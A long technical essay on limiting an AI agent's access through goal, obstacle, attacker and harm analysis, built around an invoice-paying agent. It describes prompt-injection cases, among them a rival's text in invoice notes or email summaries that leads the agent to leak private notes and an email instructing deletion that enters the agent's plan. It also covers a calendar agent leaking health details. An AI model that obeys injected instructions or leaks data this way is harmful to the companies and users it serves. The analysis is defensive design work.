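| Obstacle | ◊(@Ordered(i) ∧ □≤2d ¬OwnAccount(i)) |

OwnAccount(i) means that the payment order names an account that belongs to the supplier. The domain property is that a supplier can't receive money that goes to someone else's account. The obstacle is an order that names the wrong account. The agent copies the account number from the payee records, so this happens when the supplier's recorded account is wrong. The agent then meets all of its own payment goals, but the money goes to someone else.

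Other necessary conditions lead to other obstacles. For example, the company's account must contain enough money, and the bank's systems must be working. The analyst could also look for the causes of the wrong account number. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise stopping once there is an adequate fix and the remaining risk is acceptable given what a better fix would cost.

The full procedure takes effort, so they also provide checklists, which are quicker but don't guarantee a complete result. For anything an agent has to monitor, the information might be unavailable, late or wrong. They break "wrong" down further, and each cause could apply to a supplier's account number:

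- Someone provided a wrong number, such as a fraudster writing in the supplier's name.
- Someone or something corrupted the number after that.
- The number is out of date because the supplier has changed banks.
- The agent had the number but has lost it.
- The agent drew a wrong conclusion from correct information.
- The agent confused this supplier with another one.

The last three are failures of the agent itself, and an AI agent can fail in all three ways. The checklist also suggests another reason to keep the reading list short. Every variable that an agent's goals depend on can be late, missing or wrong, so each addition brings new obstacles.

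The search for obstacles should start from the goals at the bottom of the tree, because it is easier to see how a small, specific goal could fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier want the search to be exhaustive for safety and security goals and allow less effort elsewhere. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* reviews a partly automated technique in which a checking tool finds one sequence of events that breaks the goal and one that meets it. A learning program then proposes general conditions that explain the difference, and an analyst picks one. The cycle repeats until the set of obstacles is domain-complete.

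### Nine ways to deal with an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list standard tactics for resolving an obstacle but do not sort them by their effect on access. The last column below classifies each tactic this way using the interface rule, by which an agent reads what its goals mention and writes what they constrain. This classification is new, and nobody has tested it on real deployments.

| Tactic | What changes | Example in the invoice job | AI agent's access |
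|---|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | other subgoals replace the ones that can fail | suppliers collect their money by direct debit | depends on the new subgoals; here it shrinks |
| Agent substitution | another responsible agent takes over the goal | a clerk deals with failed payments | shrinks if the AI agent gives up a goal, grows if it takes one on |
| Prevention | a new goal forbids the obstacle | the agent corrects account numbers before it pays | grows |
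| Goal weakening | the goal stops applying when the obstacle occurs | the agent pays only verified accounts | usually grows by something to read |
| Domain transformation | the surroundings change, so the obstacle can't occur or does no harm | suppliers maintain their own account numbers on a portal | unchanged or shrinks |
| Reduction | the obstacle becomes rarer | suppliers get a small discount for reporting changes early | unchanged |
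| Restoration | the system meets the goal again after a failure | the agent repeats a payment that came back | grows |
| Mitigation | the system limits the consequences | the agent warns the supplier that the money is late | grows |
| Doing nothing | the company accepts the occasional failure | finance sorts out the odd lost payment | unchanged |

Four of the nine tactics tend to add access, for reasons that follow from their formulas. Restoration and mitigation both add a goal like "if the obstacle occurs, do something about it". Whoever takes on that goal must be able to see the obstacle and may need a new power to act on it. Weakening a goal usually adds a test to its condition, so the agent must be able to read whatever the test checks. Prevention adds the goal that the obstacle never occurs, so the agent must be able to control at least one part of the obstacle and see the rest.

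All this assumes the AI agent gets the new goal. If the company gives it to a clerk or an ordinary program, the AI agent's access list can stay the same. Who takes on the new goal probably matters more for access than which tactic produced it.

Designers can often handle the same obstacle either by giving the software more information or by letting it decide less. London's ambulance crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the dispatching software had chosen. The crew could tell the radio operator which vehicle it took, and the operator could update the software's records. Alternatively, the software could send the order to the station without naming a vehicle and let the crew choose.

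Van Lamsweerde and Letier also suggest a domain transformation that removes information. Crews could use the wrong vehicle because the order printed at the station gave the location of the incident. If only the terminal inside the chosen ambulance shows the location, a crew in another vehicle doesn't know where to go. But if that terminal breaks down, nobody knows where to go.

### Three repairs for a wrong account number

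The invoice obstacle occurs when the agent orders a payment and the recorded account is wrong. The agent controls the order but not the record. The company could let the agent control the record too, have a person deal with the problem, or make the agent hold back the order.

**Letting the agent repair the record** would require giving it write access to the payee records and a source for the right number, which in practice means suppliers' emails or the text of their invoices. Anyone can write to a company and say that a supplier has changed banks. An agent that believes such a message could update the record and pay the forger without exceeding its permissions. Write access for the agent also conflicts with the KAOS rule that at most one responsible agent controls a variable, so the finance department would have to give up control of the account numbers.

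The bank may refuse a payment to an account that is closed or doesn't exist, and the agent can then hand the problem to a clerk. The agent sees the refusal as the result of its own call, so it needs no new read access. It needs only a message channel to the clerk, which can have a fixed recipient and carry just the invoice number. The clerk phones the supplier and corrects the record. This doesn't help when the wrong number is a real account that belongs to someone else, because the bank may accept the order, and the clerk then learns of the mistake when the supplier complains.

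**Pay only verified accounts.** Suppose the payee records have a yes/no field, Verified, which the finance department sets after checking the number with the supplier. Two of the agent's goals change:

- Friday ∧ Payable(i) ∧ Verified(i) ⇒ ◊≤1d Ordered(i)
- @Ordered(i) ⇒ •(Payable(i) ∧ Verified(i))

Changing only the first goal would free the agent from the duty to pay unverified accounts but still let it pay them, so the second goal forbids those payments. When a goal is weakened, van Lamsweerde and Letier have the analyst carry the new condition through the rest of the goal tree as a separate step. Here, the finance department gets the new goal of verifying each account before its invoices fall due. If the department is late, the supplier waits, but the agent still pays on a later Friday.

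| Repair | New things to read | New things to write | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repairs the record | suppliers' emails or invoice text | payee records | a forged letter can redirect payments |
| Clerk repairs the record | none | messages to the clerk | misses wrong accounts that the bank accepts |
| Agent pays only verified accounts | one yes/no field | none | suppliers wait if finance is slow |

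For most companies, the best choice is probably to pay only verified accounts and have a clerk handle whatever still goes wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that resolving one obstacle often requires several new goals. The two repairs here add one field and one message channel to the access list. If the company already uses a wrapper tool that returns only the invoices ready for payment, the wrapper can read the field, and the AI agent needs only the channel.

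The finance department's check has to work even when the obstacle is present. In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde set two conditions for a valid countermeasure. The obstacle must not defeat the countermeasure, and the countermeasure must help guarantee some goal further up the tree, or a weaker version of it. An email to the supplier's recorded address, asking it to confirm the account number, can fail the first condition, because a forger who has changed both the number and the address will receive the email and confirm the false number. The clerk should phone a number from a separate source, such as the signed contract. The contract is on the shared drive, so the clerk needs access to it, but the AI agent still doesn't.

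### Why a robust goal usually needs more access

An agent often needs more access to realize a robust goal than an ideal one. In the invoice job, an agent with the original list can't realize the new goal because it can't tell a verified account from an unverified one, which is a lack of monitorability in the terms of the realizability theorem.

In *Using obstacle analysis to identify contingency requirements on an unpiloted aerial vehicle* (2006), Lutz, Patterson-Hine and colleagues applied the method to two small helicopters that NASA was adapting to fly autonomously. One goal was to store camera images, and one obstacle was that the images might not fit in memory. A possible fix was to keep the images most likely to show the target, based on the helicopter's position, its orientation and the camera angle. This required GPS data, which the camera software could not access.

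Most of the new software requirements the team found involved something the software lacked but needed to detect or handle a problem, usually data. In other cases, the software needed to change a setting it did not control, such as the image quality in poor light or the minimum priority for storing an image.

Agent substitution was the tactic that applied most often, and on the helicopters it gave the onboard software more access. People on the ground could not always react in time, so the engineers moved responsibilities to the software. In an office, a payment can usually wait until a clerk has looked at it, so a company can use the same tactic to give the clerk the responsibility and keep access away from its AI agent.

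The helicopter project is useful evidence because the team was independent of the method's developers and used the method on a working system. But it is only one project, and its purpose was to make the software more autonomous. Nobody had tried to give the software the least access possible, so the project doesn't show how much extra access robustness requires.

Lutz and colleagues also report that new equipment brought new obstacles. After the project added a laser, the team had to consider how the laser could fail and whether anyone would notice. A new tool for an AI agent also brings new obstacles. The team sometimes switched off autonomous features for a test and gave control back to people, and then had to verify that the reduced system could still handle the known obstacles. Likewise, a company that wants to remove a permission should first check which obstacle the permission was meant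 to handle, which is easy if someone wrote that down.

The company should therefore do obstacle analysis before deciding what access to grant the agent. Otherwise it will discover missing permissions one at a time, during failures, when somebody under pressure may well grant the bank's entire "payments" permission to fix the problem.

### The London ambulance study

The main evidence from the method's developers is a study of the London Ambulance Service. Its new computerised dispatch system failed twice in October and November 1992, and an official inquiry published a report the following year. Van Lamsweerde and Letier used that report to reconstruct the goals the system should have met.

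They started from the obvious goal that every incident gets resolved and split it into subgoals, adding others that the inquiry report stated or implied. They found some missing goals by writing the goals as formulas and applying refinement patterns. They stopped when each goal had a single responsible agent. There were nine kinds of agent, including the dispatching software, the vehicle-location system, the communications network, the printers at the stations and the ambulance crews.

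They then derived obstacles to each of these goals with a mixture of regression, patterns and checklists, and compared the results with what had happened. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, the obstacles covered the various problems that occurred during the two failures, along with many that could have occurred but didn't. They print the detailed comparison for two branches of the goal tree, one about sending an ambulance and one about knowing that it has left. Leaving aside finer causes, these branches have about 35 obstacles, and eight have an event from 1992 beside them. For example:

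| Obstacle | What happened in 1992 |
|---|---|
| the software doesn't send the order | no telephone line was free |
| the order doesn't reach the station | radio congestion and blackspots |
| another ambulance takes the order | crews took a different vehicle |
| the crew doesn't confirm that it has left | crews didn't press the status buttons |
| the software ignores the confirmation | the system failed to catch all the data |

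Many of these failures gave the software wrong information about where the ambulances were and which were free. An AI agent that works from company records can likewise follow its goals perfectly and still do the wrong thing because someone forgot to press a button.

The study also includes a fix that narrowed the software's options. Ambulances could get lost in unfamiliar parts of the city. The older system divided London into areas and sent ambulances only to incidents in their own area. The system that failed dropped this rule, and its replacement restored the rule.

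A comparison like this shows that the method can describe the failures precisely and that its obstacles come with plausible fixes, but not that analysts would have found the obstacles in 1991. The method's developers built the goal tree from the same report that describes the failures, so they knew what they were looking for. They did not ask a second team to repeat the analysis or compare the method with one that takes less work, such as an ordinary safety checklist. The 27 or so obstacles without a matching event could reflect good foresight or wasted effort. Van Lamsweerde and Letier write only that handling the obstacles early would "hopefully" have made such failures impossible.

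They report one other check, on a meeting scheduler. The method produced all 17 obstacles that another researcher, Colin Potts, had identified informally, plus a dozen more. This is a better test of coverage because Potts had made the list, although they again knew the answers in advance.

### Which obstacles deserve extra access

Obstacles soon outnumber goals. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) models a carpooling service with 39 goals and 98 obstacles. If an AI agent got extra access for every obstacle, its access list would no longer be small. To handle this, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde estimate how often each obstacle occurs and how much it harms the goals that matter.

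In their framework, the probability of a goal is the share of cases, among those in which its condition arises, where the system does what the goal requires. Each goal gets two numbers. The required degree of satisfaction is the lowest acceptable probability, which may come from a regulation or a contract. The estimated probability of satisfaction is what the system will achieve given its obstacles. The severity of violation is the difference:

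severity = required − estimated.

A positive severity means that the system falls short.

Analysts begin with the most specific obstacles, for which there may be statistics, and work upwards. If an obstacle O needs two causes at once, then

P(O) = P(O1) × P(O2) × P(O | O1, O2).

If any one of several independent causes can produce it, then

P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O1) × P(O | O1)) × (1 − P(O2) × P(O | O2)) × ...

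Their example uses illustrative figures for an ambulance service. A fifth of ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, a tenth have a broken GPS device, and 95% of those with both problems get lost, so 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9% of ambulances get lost. With traffic jams (2%) and breakdowns (0.5%) added, about 4.3% of the ambulances on their way arrive late. Once the other steps are included, such as choosing an ambulance and alerting its crew, ambulances in the model meet the 14-minute target in 92.8% of cases. The standard requires 95%, so the severity, or shortfall, is 2.2 percentage points. Fully resolving any one of the three driving problems would still leave the service below 95%, but resolving any two would be enough.

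The same calculation can help a company decide what access to grant. Suppose it wants 99% of ordered payments to reach the supplier within two days. It estimates that the recorded account is wrong for 1% of payments, that its own bank account holds too little money for 0.3%, and that the bank is too slow for 0.2%. Any one of these problems makes the payment fail. The estimated probability that a payment arrives on time is then 0.99 × 0.997 × 0.998, or 98.5%, which is half a percentage point below the target.

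Suppose also that paying only verified accounts would cut wrong accounts to 0.1%, and that letting the agent correct the records would cut them to 0.05%. All these figures are invented, but a company would make this kind of comparison.

| Change to the agent's access | Payments that arrive in time | Meets 99%? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.5% | no |
| read the bank balance, and wait if it is too low | 98.8% | no |
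| read the Verified field | 99.4% | yes |
| write to the payee records | 99.45% | yes |

Reading the balance isn't enough by itself, and it is unnecessary once the agent reads the Verified field. Write access to the payee records would save about one more payment in 2,000, which is too little to justify letting the agent redirect all of them. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, selects the countermeasures that most improve the satisfaction of high-level goals at the lowest cost. A company could apply this to permissions by counting each extra one against the countermeasure that needs it.

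The result depends heavily on which goal the company measures. The table counts only payments that the agent orders, so an invoice waiting for verification doesn't count as a failure. It would count as one under the broader goal that suppliers have their money by the due date. If finance fails to verify 3% of accounts in time, roughly 3% of payments will be late, and the Verified field could increase that share. The company should do the calculation for both goals.

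The calculation also counts a lost 40-euro payment the same as a lost 5,000-euro payment. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde let analysts give some goals more weight than others, but severity measures only how far a goal falls below its required level. The danger of write access is a rare and expensive fraud, which hardly affects the share of payments that arrive. To make this danger visible, the company needs a separate Avoid goal, such as "no payment goes to an account that the supplier didn't choose", with a required level close to 100%. It should then estimate the obstacles that the new permission would create.

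Those estimates will be rough. Cailliau warns that expert judgements can be biased and that data can be sparse, expensive or out of date, and he adds margins of uncertainty and monitoring of the running system to the framework. Attacks are even harder to estimate, because a forged letter that works once will probably lead attackers to send more, whereas GPS devices don't break more often because earlier failures caused trouble. For attacks, a low past frequency is therefore weak evidence that extra access is safe.

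## Starting from harms instead of needs

Everything on the invoice agent's access list is there because some goal needs it. The opposite approach is to list what must never happen and restrict whatever could lead to it. The main argument for this approach is that two tools can each be necessary and harmless alone but dangerous together, and checking only whether each tool is needed would allow both.

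### Two permissions that are safe apart

Suppose the agent must also email a supplier within a day of the manager putting an invoice on hold, and explain why. It needs permission both to read the manager's notes on the invoice and to send email, so both belong on the list. But the notes are private. One might record that the company is short of cash until the 20th, another that it plans to drop the supplier in March. With both permissions, the agent can send this information to the supplier or anyone else.

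The company could add an Avoid goal to keep suppliers from learning a private reason. The agent's permissions would stay the same, because it still needs the notes and the email tool for its other goals.

Such combinations seem to be common. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool. The testers had built their software to look for multi-tool flaws, so the true share may be lower.

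The crude remedy is to forbid risky combinations outright. Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft built a system that does this. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether it can send data out of the organisation. Before a session starts, the system merges the policies of the requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting, so adding a tool can never loosen the restrictions. It rejects the whole set of tools if the merged policy contradicts itself.

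Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools. By default, the system requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session, and it blocks 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode lets tools of different levels work together as long as nothing above "public" can leave, and it blocks 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. They point out that these rates depend on how the policies in their catalogue are spread across the levels. The rates don't measure how many useful jobs the system would stop.

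It would stop the invoice job, because in both modes the email sender can't share a session with a tool under any other policy. An agent that has to query a database and then email a supplier therefore can't start. Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a company can notice and correct a wrong refusal but can't take back a leak. That is a fair argument for a default, but the company still wants to tell its suppliers about delays, so it has to find out which uses of the two tools do harm and forbid only those.

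### Working out what an attacker wants

Obstacle analysis covers the ways a goal can fail. *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) adds a counterpart to KAOS that covers people who want the goal to fail. An attacker's goal is called an anti-goal. Motives matter because they change what is likely. In van Lamsweerde's example, several planes hit neighbouring buildings at almost the same time. An analyst of air traffic control would miss this possibility or dismiss it as a coincidence unless the model included terrorists.

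The method has six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. Negate each security goal. The result is an initial anti-goal.
2. Ask who would benefit from it.
3. Ask why they would want it. This leads to broader anti-goals, and to other ways of reaching them.
4. Ask how they could achieve it, and keep splitting the anti-goal until each piece is either something the attacker can do or a weakness of the attacked software.
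5. List what the attacker has to monitor and control.
6. Work out which operations would do the job, such as eavesdropping or systematic guessing.

Splitting stops once a single agent can realize each piece, as with ordinary goals. Van Lamsweerde later added the worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the whole goal model, the domain properties and the operations.

His main example is a thief who wants both the number and the PIN of a bank account. The thief could fix an account number and try PINs, which banks prevent by allowing only a few attempts per account. Or the thief could fix a PIN and try account numbers. That limit doesn't help there, because the thief tries each account only once. The second branch matches an already reported real attack.

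For the invoice agent, suppose a rival wants to know what the company's notes record about a competitor. The attack needs all of the following:

| Piece of the plan | Kind |
|---|---|
| the rival's text reaches the agent, for example because the manager pasted an email into the notes | attacker's capability |
| the agent follows instructions in that text | weakness of the model |
| the agent can read the competitor's notes in the same session | weakness of the grant |
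| the agent can email those notes to the rival | weakness of the grant |

Since the plan needs every piece, the company can stop it by removing any one. The bank had to block both branches of the attack because the thief needed only one. Besides the usual tactics for obstacles, van Lamsweerde lists three for attacks: hiding the weakness from the attacker, taking the attacker's condition out of the attacker's control, and forbidding the weakness. The company could keep suppliers' text out of the notes, or start a new session for each invoice so the agent never holds two suppliers' notes at once. Making the model ignore the instructions would also work, but no change to the agent's access can guarantee that.

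By 2004 the basic goal method had been used in more than 25 industrial projects, but the attacker version had been tried in only four case studies. In one of these, about a CD shop, the analysis found weaknesses that attackers had already exploited, such as guessable order numbers. As with the ambulance study, this is weaker evidence for the method than finding problems before they occur.

### Who owns the information, and who may pass it on

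Much of the harm in the invoice example involves no attacker. The agent tells a supplier something that the manager never agreed to share. A group around the University of Trento built models for this kind of problem. Their paper *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of delegation. Delegating execution gives someone a duty to do at least the job, while delegating permission lets them do at most the job. The duty and the permission often come from different people. In the paper's running example, a university officer asks the manager of the student IT system for data on student performance, but only the students, who own their records, can permit its use.

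The models also record whom each party trusts, separately for doing the work and for staying within a permission. Where trust is missing, a trusted monitor can take its place. Rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, then derive the consequences. Slightly simplified, the central ones are:

- should_do(B, s) ← delegateChain(exec, A, B, s) ∧ provides(B, s)
- has_per(B, s) ← delegateChain(perm, A, B, s) ∧ has_per(A, s)
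- can_execute(B, s) ← should_do(B, s) ∧ has_per(B, s)

B has a duty to perform a service s if someone has passed the job to B, directly or through others, and B is able to do it. B has permission to perform s if the owner granted it to B, directly or through a chain of others who held it. B can perform s only with both the duty and the permission.

Let s be "tell the supplier why the invoice is on hold". The finance department delegates execution of s to the agent. The manager owns s because the reasons are in the manager's notes, but the manager has delegated nothing. The software can derive the agent's duty but not its permission, so s fails the check that finance can get what it asked for. In practice the agent would have sent the email anyway, because the database and the mail server would both have accepted its calls.

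Suppose the manager then gives permission. Another check requires the owner to trust everyone who receives a permission, or to trust someone who monitors them. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so if no reason to trust the agent is recorded, this check also fails until the company adds a monitor.

A need-to-know analysis looks for surplus permissions by marking everyone who must hold a permission, either to do the job or to pass the permission to someone who does. In one example from Giorgini and colleagues, two officers pass a student's consent to the faculty secretariat, but only one of them needs to have it. This is close to least privilege, but the analysis starts from owners and duties rather than a list of tools.

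The concepts came from a large case study on Italian privacy law, so they suit real organisations. But the checks find faults only in a model that people have drawn. They can show that somebody must monitor the agent's emails, but not what the monitor should look for.

### From losses to rules on tool calls

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method from fields such as aviation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its usual steps, which go from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and then to safety constraints. A control action can be unsafe because someone omits it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. The paper applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. One hazard it identifies is that somebody emails a report while validation errors are still open. Emailing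 reports is a normal part of the job, and is unsafe here only because of the timing.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that call tools. Its example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling clashes, with tools to list events, update an event and send an email. A user books an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, giving the reason in the subject line. It discloses the user's private health information even though nobody attacked it and it used only the tools it needed.

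The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value timely news. The corresponding possible losses are a leak of private information and a late notice. The analyst looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are worth preventing, and writes requirements. In this example, notices must contain only essential details, leaving out private reasons unless the user authorises sharing them, and attendees must hear promptly about every change.

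A program can't enforce "essential details", so the next step turns the requirements into rules about tool calls:

- All details of an event are private to anyone who isn't attending it, and whatever the agent derives from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- After each update, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

The privacy rule concerns data flow, and the notice rule concerns the order of calls. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four tiers, and the invoice agent's rules fit those tiers.

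| Tier | Calendar agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | private details in an email | private notes in an email |
| Always require | a notice to each attendee after a change | a notice to the supplier after a hold |
| Allow without asking | the first notice to each attendee | the first notice to the contact on file |
| Ask a person | an email that would include a private detail | an email that would include a private reason |

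A separate program should check each call before it runs, so that the rules hold whatever the model decides. To do this, the program needs to know what kind of data the call involves. The Model Context Protocol has only optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to carry labels for what it can do (read, write, execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The checker could then block any flow from "private" data to a tool that writes to the outside, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". For tools from an open market, someone would also have to verify the labels.

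Rules can easily be too strict. For example, Doshi and colleagues mention the conservative option of blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash before it can notify everyone, so the block would stop every notice that the other rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which avoids this problem.

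They tested the rules on a model of the labelled tools written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all sequences of events up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. This shows that the rules are consistent and still allow the agent to do the job, at least within the length searched and if the labels are right. The test did not involve a language model. The checking program, trials with real tools, the work of labelling and the number of questions users would face were left for future work.

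### When the permissions belong to different agents

The dangerous combination can be spread across several agents. Suppose the company adds an inbox agent that reads suppliers' emails and writes summaries into the invoice notes. The invoice agent can't read email, which was supposed to keep strangers from giving it instructions, but a stranger's words can now reach it through the summaries. Both agents have short tool lists, and a reviewer who checked each list separately would find nothing wrong.

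*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such cases. In its method, an arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can message each other. Messaging creates arrows in both directions, because a reply can also carry instructions. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it is permitted to do, plus everything permitted to the agents it can reach by following arrows. The inbox agent's effective autonomy includes ordering payments.

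Drawing every arrow would connect nearly everything in a large company, so Parisel keeps only those that span a large enough distance. The distance between two actions a and b is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. (Two actions on the same resource have distance zero.) If finance and engineering only meet one level below the top, and F is 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The company chooses a threshold θ for arrows and a separate limit τ for how far one agent's effective autonomy may stretch.

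A system has least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than τ.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents can collude.

Collusion here covers three cases, with or without intent: an agent can influence another whose access it approves, an agent can influence whoever approves its own access, or agents can together reach two areas the company wants to keep apart. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes the evidence for a review, and another reads it and decides whether to release a file to the first. Both are at about 0.22, well below the limit τ of 0.5, but the check flags them because the first agent can influence the one deciding on its access.

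Unlike a permission review, the theory gives a company something to compute before it deploys a second or third agent. But the example is invented, and Parisel leaves to future work how to set θ and τ and how many of the warnings are useful. The model also doesn't represent time, so it treats a summary that arrives before a payment the same as one that arrives after it. And it assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it.

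### Does harm analysis leave out the tools?

An obvious objection is that the company still can't determine from any of this which tools the agent needs. An agent with no tools leaks nothing and satisfies every prohibition. The rule requiring notices doesn't exclude such an agent, because Doshi and colleagues apply it only after an update. A calendar agent that never reads or changes an event breaks neither of their rules, but it leaves the clash unresolved.

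The objection is right, but a list of tools has its own limitation. It lets the agent use the permitted tools in any order. Suppose the company wants to let the agent read private notes and send emails, but not send an email after reading a note. Granting both operations allows the forbidden sequence, and granting only one blocks sequences the company wants to allow. No list of permissions can express this rule, so the company needs a mechanism that records what the agent has already read.

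Schneider and colleagues' system has such a memory. In one of their three demonstrations, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries salaries. The query succeeds but permanently marks the session as confidential. When the agent then tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the call and ends the session. If the agent had read only public data, it could have sent its results out.

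Harm analysis on its own also by default allows anything nobody thought to forbid, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access. Working out the needs first leaves far fewer combinations of tools to check for harm. An assistant with 40 tools has 1,560 ordered pairs of different tools and 59,280 ordered triples. If the goals cut the list to four tools, 12 pairs and 24 triples remain, and an analyst can go through those in an afternoon.

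### Both analyses on one notice

The company starts with a goal for the notice about held invoices. Reason(i) is what the manager wrote, and Told(i, c, r) means that contact c has heard reason r.

@OnHold(i) ∧ Contact(i) = c ∧ Reason(i) = r ⇒ ◊≤1d Told(i, c, r)

This gives the agent read access to the hold status, the contact and the reason, and permission to send email. The harm analysis adds the Avoid goal that no supplier learns a private reason.

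The two goals don't contradict each other, since many reasons are harmless ("the purchase order number is missing"). They clash only when an invoice is on hold for a private reason. Van Lamsweerde calls goals divergent if there is such a boundary condition B. B must be possible, the goals and the domain properties can't all be true when B holds, and dropping any one goal must remove the contradiction. His example is a journal that wants to keep reviewers anonymous and to pass on their reports unaltered. These goals clash when the reviewer is the only French expert in the field and makes typically French mistakes in English.

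The journal can avoid that reviewer or correct the English. The company can weaken its first goal so that, when the reason is private, the supplier hears only that the invoice is under review. The agent then also needs to know whether the reason is private, which the manager has to record, but it no longer needs the private reasons themselves. A small tool can return either a shareable reason or the words "under review", so that the agent never sees a private one.

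| | From the goals alone | After the harm analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | every reason for a hold | only reasons marked as shareable |
| Email | any address | the contact on file for that invoice |
| Account numbers | the agent reads them | only the payment wrapper reads them |
| Sessions | no rule | a new one for each invoice |
| Notices | one within a day of a hold | the same |

The harm analysis removed no tools but narrowed most of them. It also added work, because someone has to build the tool and the manager has to mark the reasons. An unmarked reason should count as private, so that if the manager forgets to mark one, nothing leaks and the result is a vague email and perhaps an annoyed phone call.

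Each countermeasure is a new goal that can itself fail or be attacked, so the company should repeat the analysis for each one. For instance, a supplier might get the contact on file changed to an address of its choosing. In 2004, van Lamsweerde left open the question of when to stop. The company should probably follow the same rule as for obstacles and stop when the remaining risk costs less than the next fix.

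## Working out access automatically, from the task text or from trials

The invoice job runs every Friday, so the company can justify spending a few days analyzing its goals, obstacles and attackers. That analysis is impractical for an assistant that gets fifty different requests a day. Two groups of methods don't need a hand-built goal model. The first computes access when a task arrives, from the text of the request or from the agent's plan. The second runs tasks in a test environment with some tools missing and records whether the agent still succeeds.

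### From a plan to a set of permissions

In MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, the agent first lists the calls it plans to make, and the system works out which permissions those calls require. MiniScope asks the user to approve any permission the agent doesn't already have, then checks every later call against what the user approved. The agent never sees the user's real credentials.

MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to arrange its permissions in a hierarchy, placing permission A below permission B if B covers everything A covers and more. Choosing the narrowest permission for each planned call and combining the results can grant too much access when several permissions allow the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. Suppose a bank offers three permissions, and the agent has to list payments and create a payment.

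| Permission | Operations |
|---|---|
| A | list payments, list payees |
| B | create a payment, cancel a payment |
| C | list payments, create a payment, download a receipt |

The narrowest choice for each call gives A and B, which together cover four operations. C alone covers three.

Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each permission v gets a variable x(v), which is 1 if the grant includes v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

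Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that, for every planned call, the grant includes at least one permission that allows it. Zhu and colleagues base the cost of a permission on the number of operations it covers. For permissions the user has already granted, the solver fixes x(v) at 1, so it looks for the cheapest addition. All this is fast: solving and checking together added 1–6% to the agent's running time.

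The cost formula has a flaw, at least if the cost is simply the number of operations. Adding up costs counts shared operations twice. Say the agent needs one operation from permission P and another from permission Q. Each covers three operations, two of which they share, so together they cover four. A broader permission R covers those four and a fifth. P and Q cost 6 and R costs 5, so the solver grants R, even though the footprint of P and Q lies strictly inside R's. By the definition in Xu, R is not a minimal grant. Counting each operation once would fix this, and Zhu and colleagues allow developers to replace the cost formula. (Where a task has several minimal grants, the solver still returns only one of them.)

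Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the solver, using requests written by a language model for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave five models the plan and the full list of which permission allows which call, and asked for the least access the plan needed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver on 70–83% of requests, and two open-weight models did so on 20–34%. GPT-5's grants covered 3–12% more operations than the solver's on average. When a request involved several applications, Qwen3-30B's grants covered more than twice as many operations as the solver's. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a model for a calculation that a program can do exactly with little compute.

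Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although the interface offered only reading. Checking connectors may be the solver's best use, because a connector has a fixed list of actions, so nobody has to guess what it will need.

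When the solver works from an agent's own plan, mistakes in the plan carry over into the permissions it selects. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an event next week, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver then finds the smallest permission that allows deletion, and the user has to notice the problem. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. People who see that many prompts may well stop reading them.

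### From the request to individual calls

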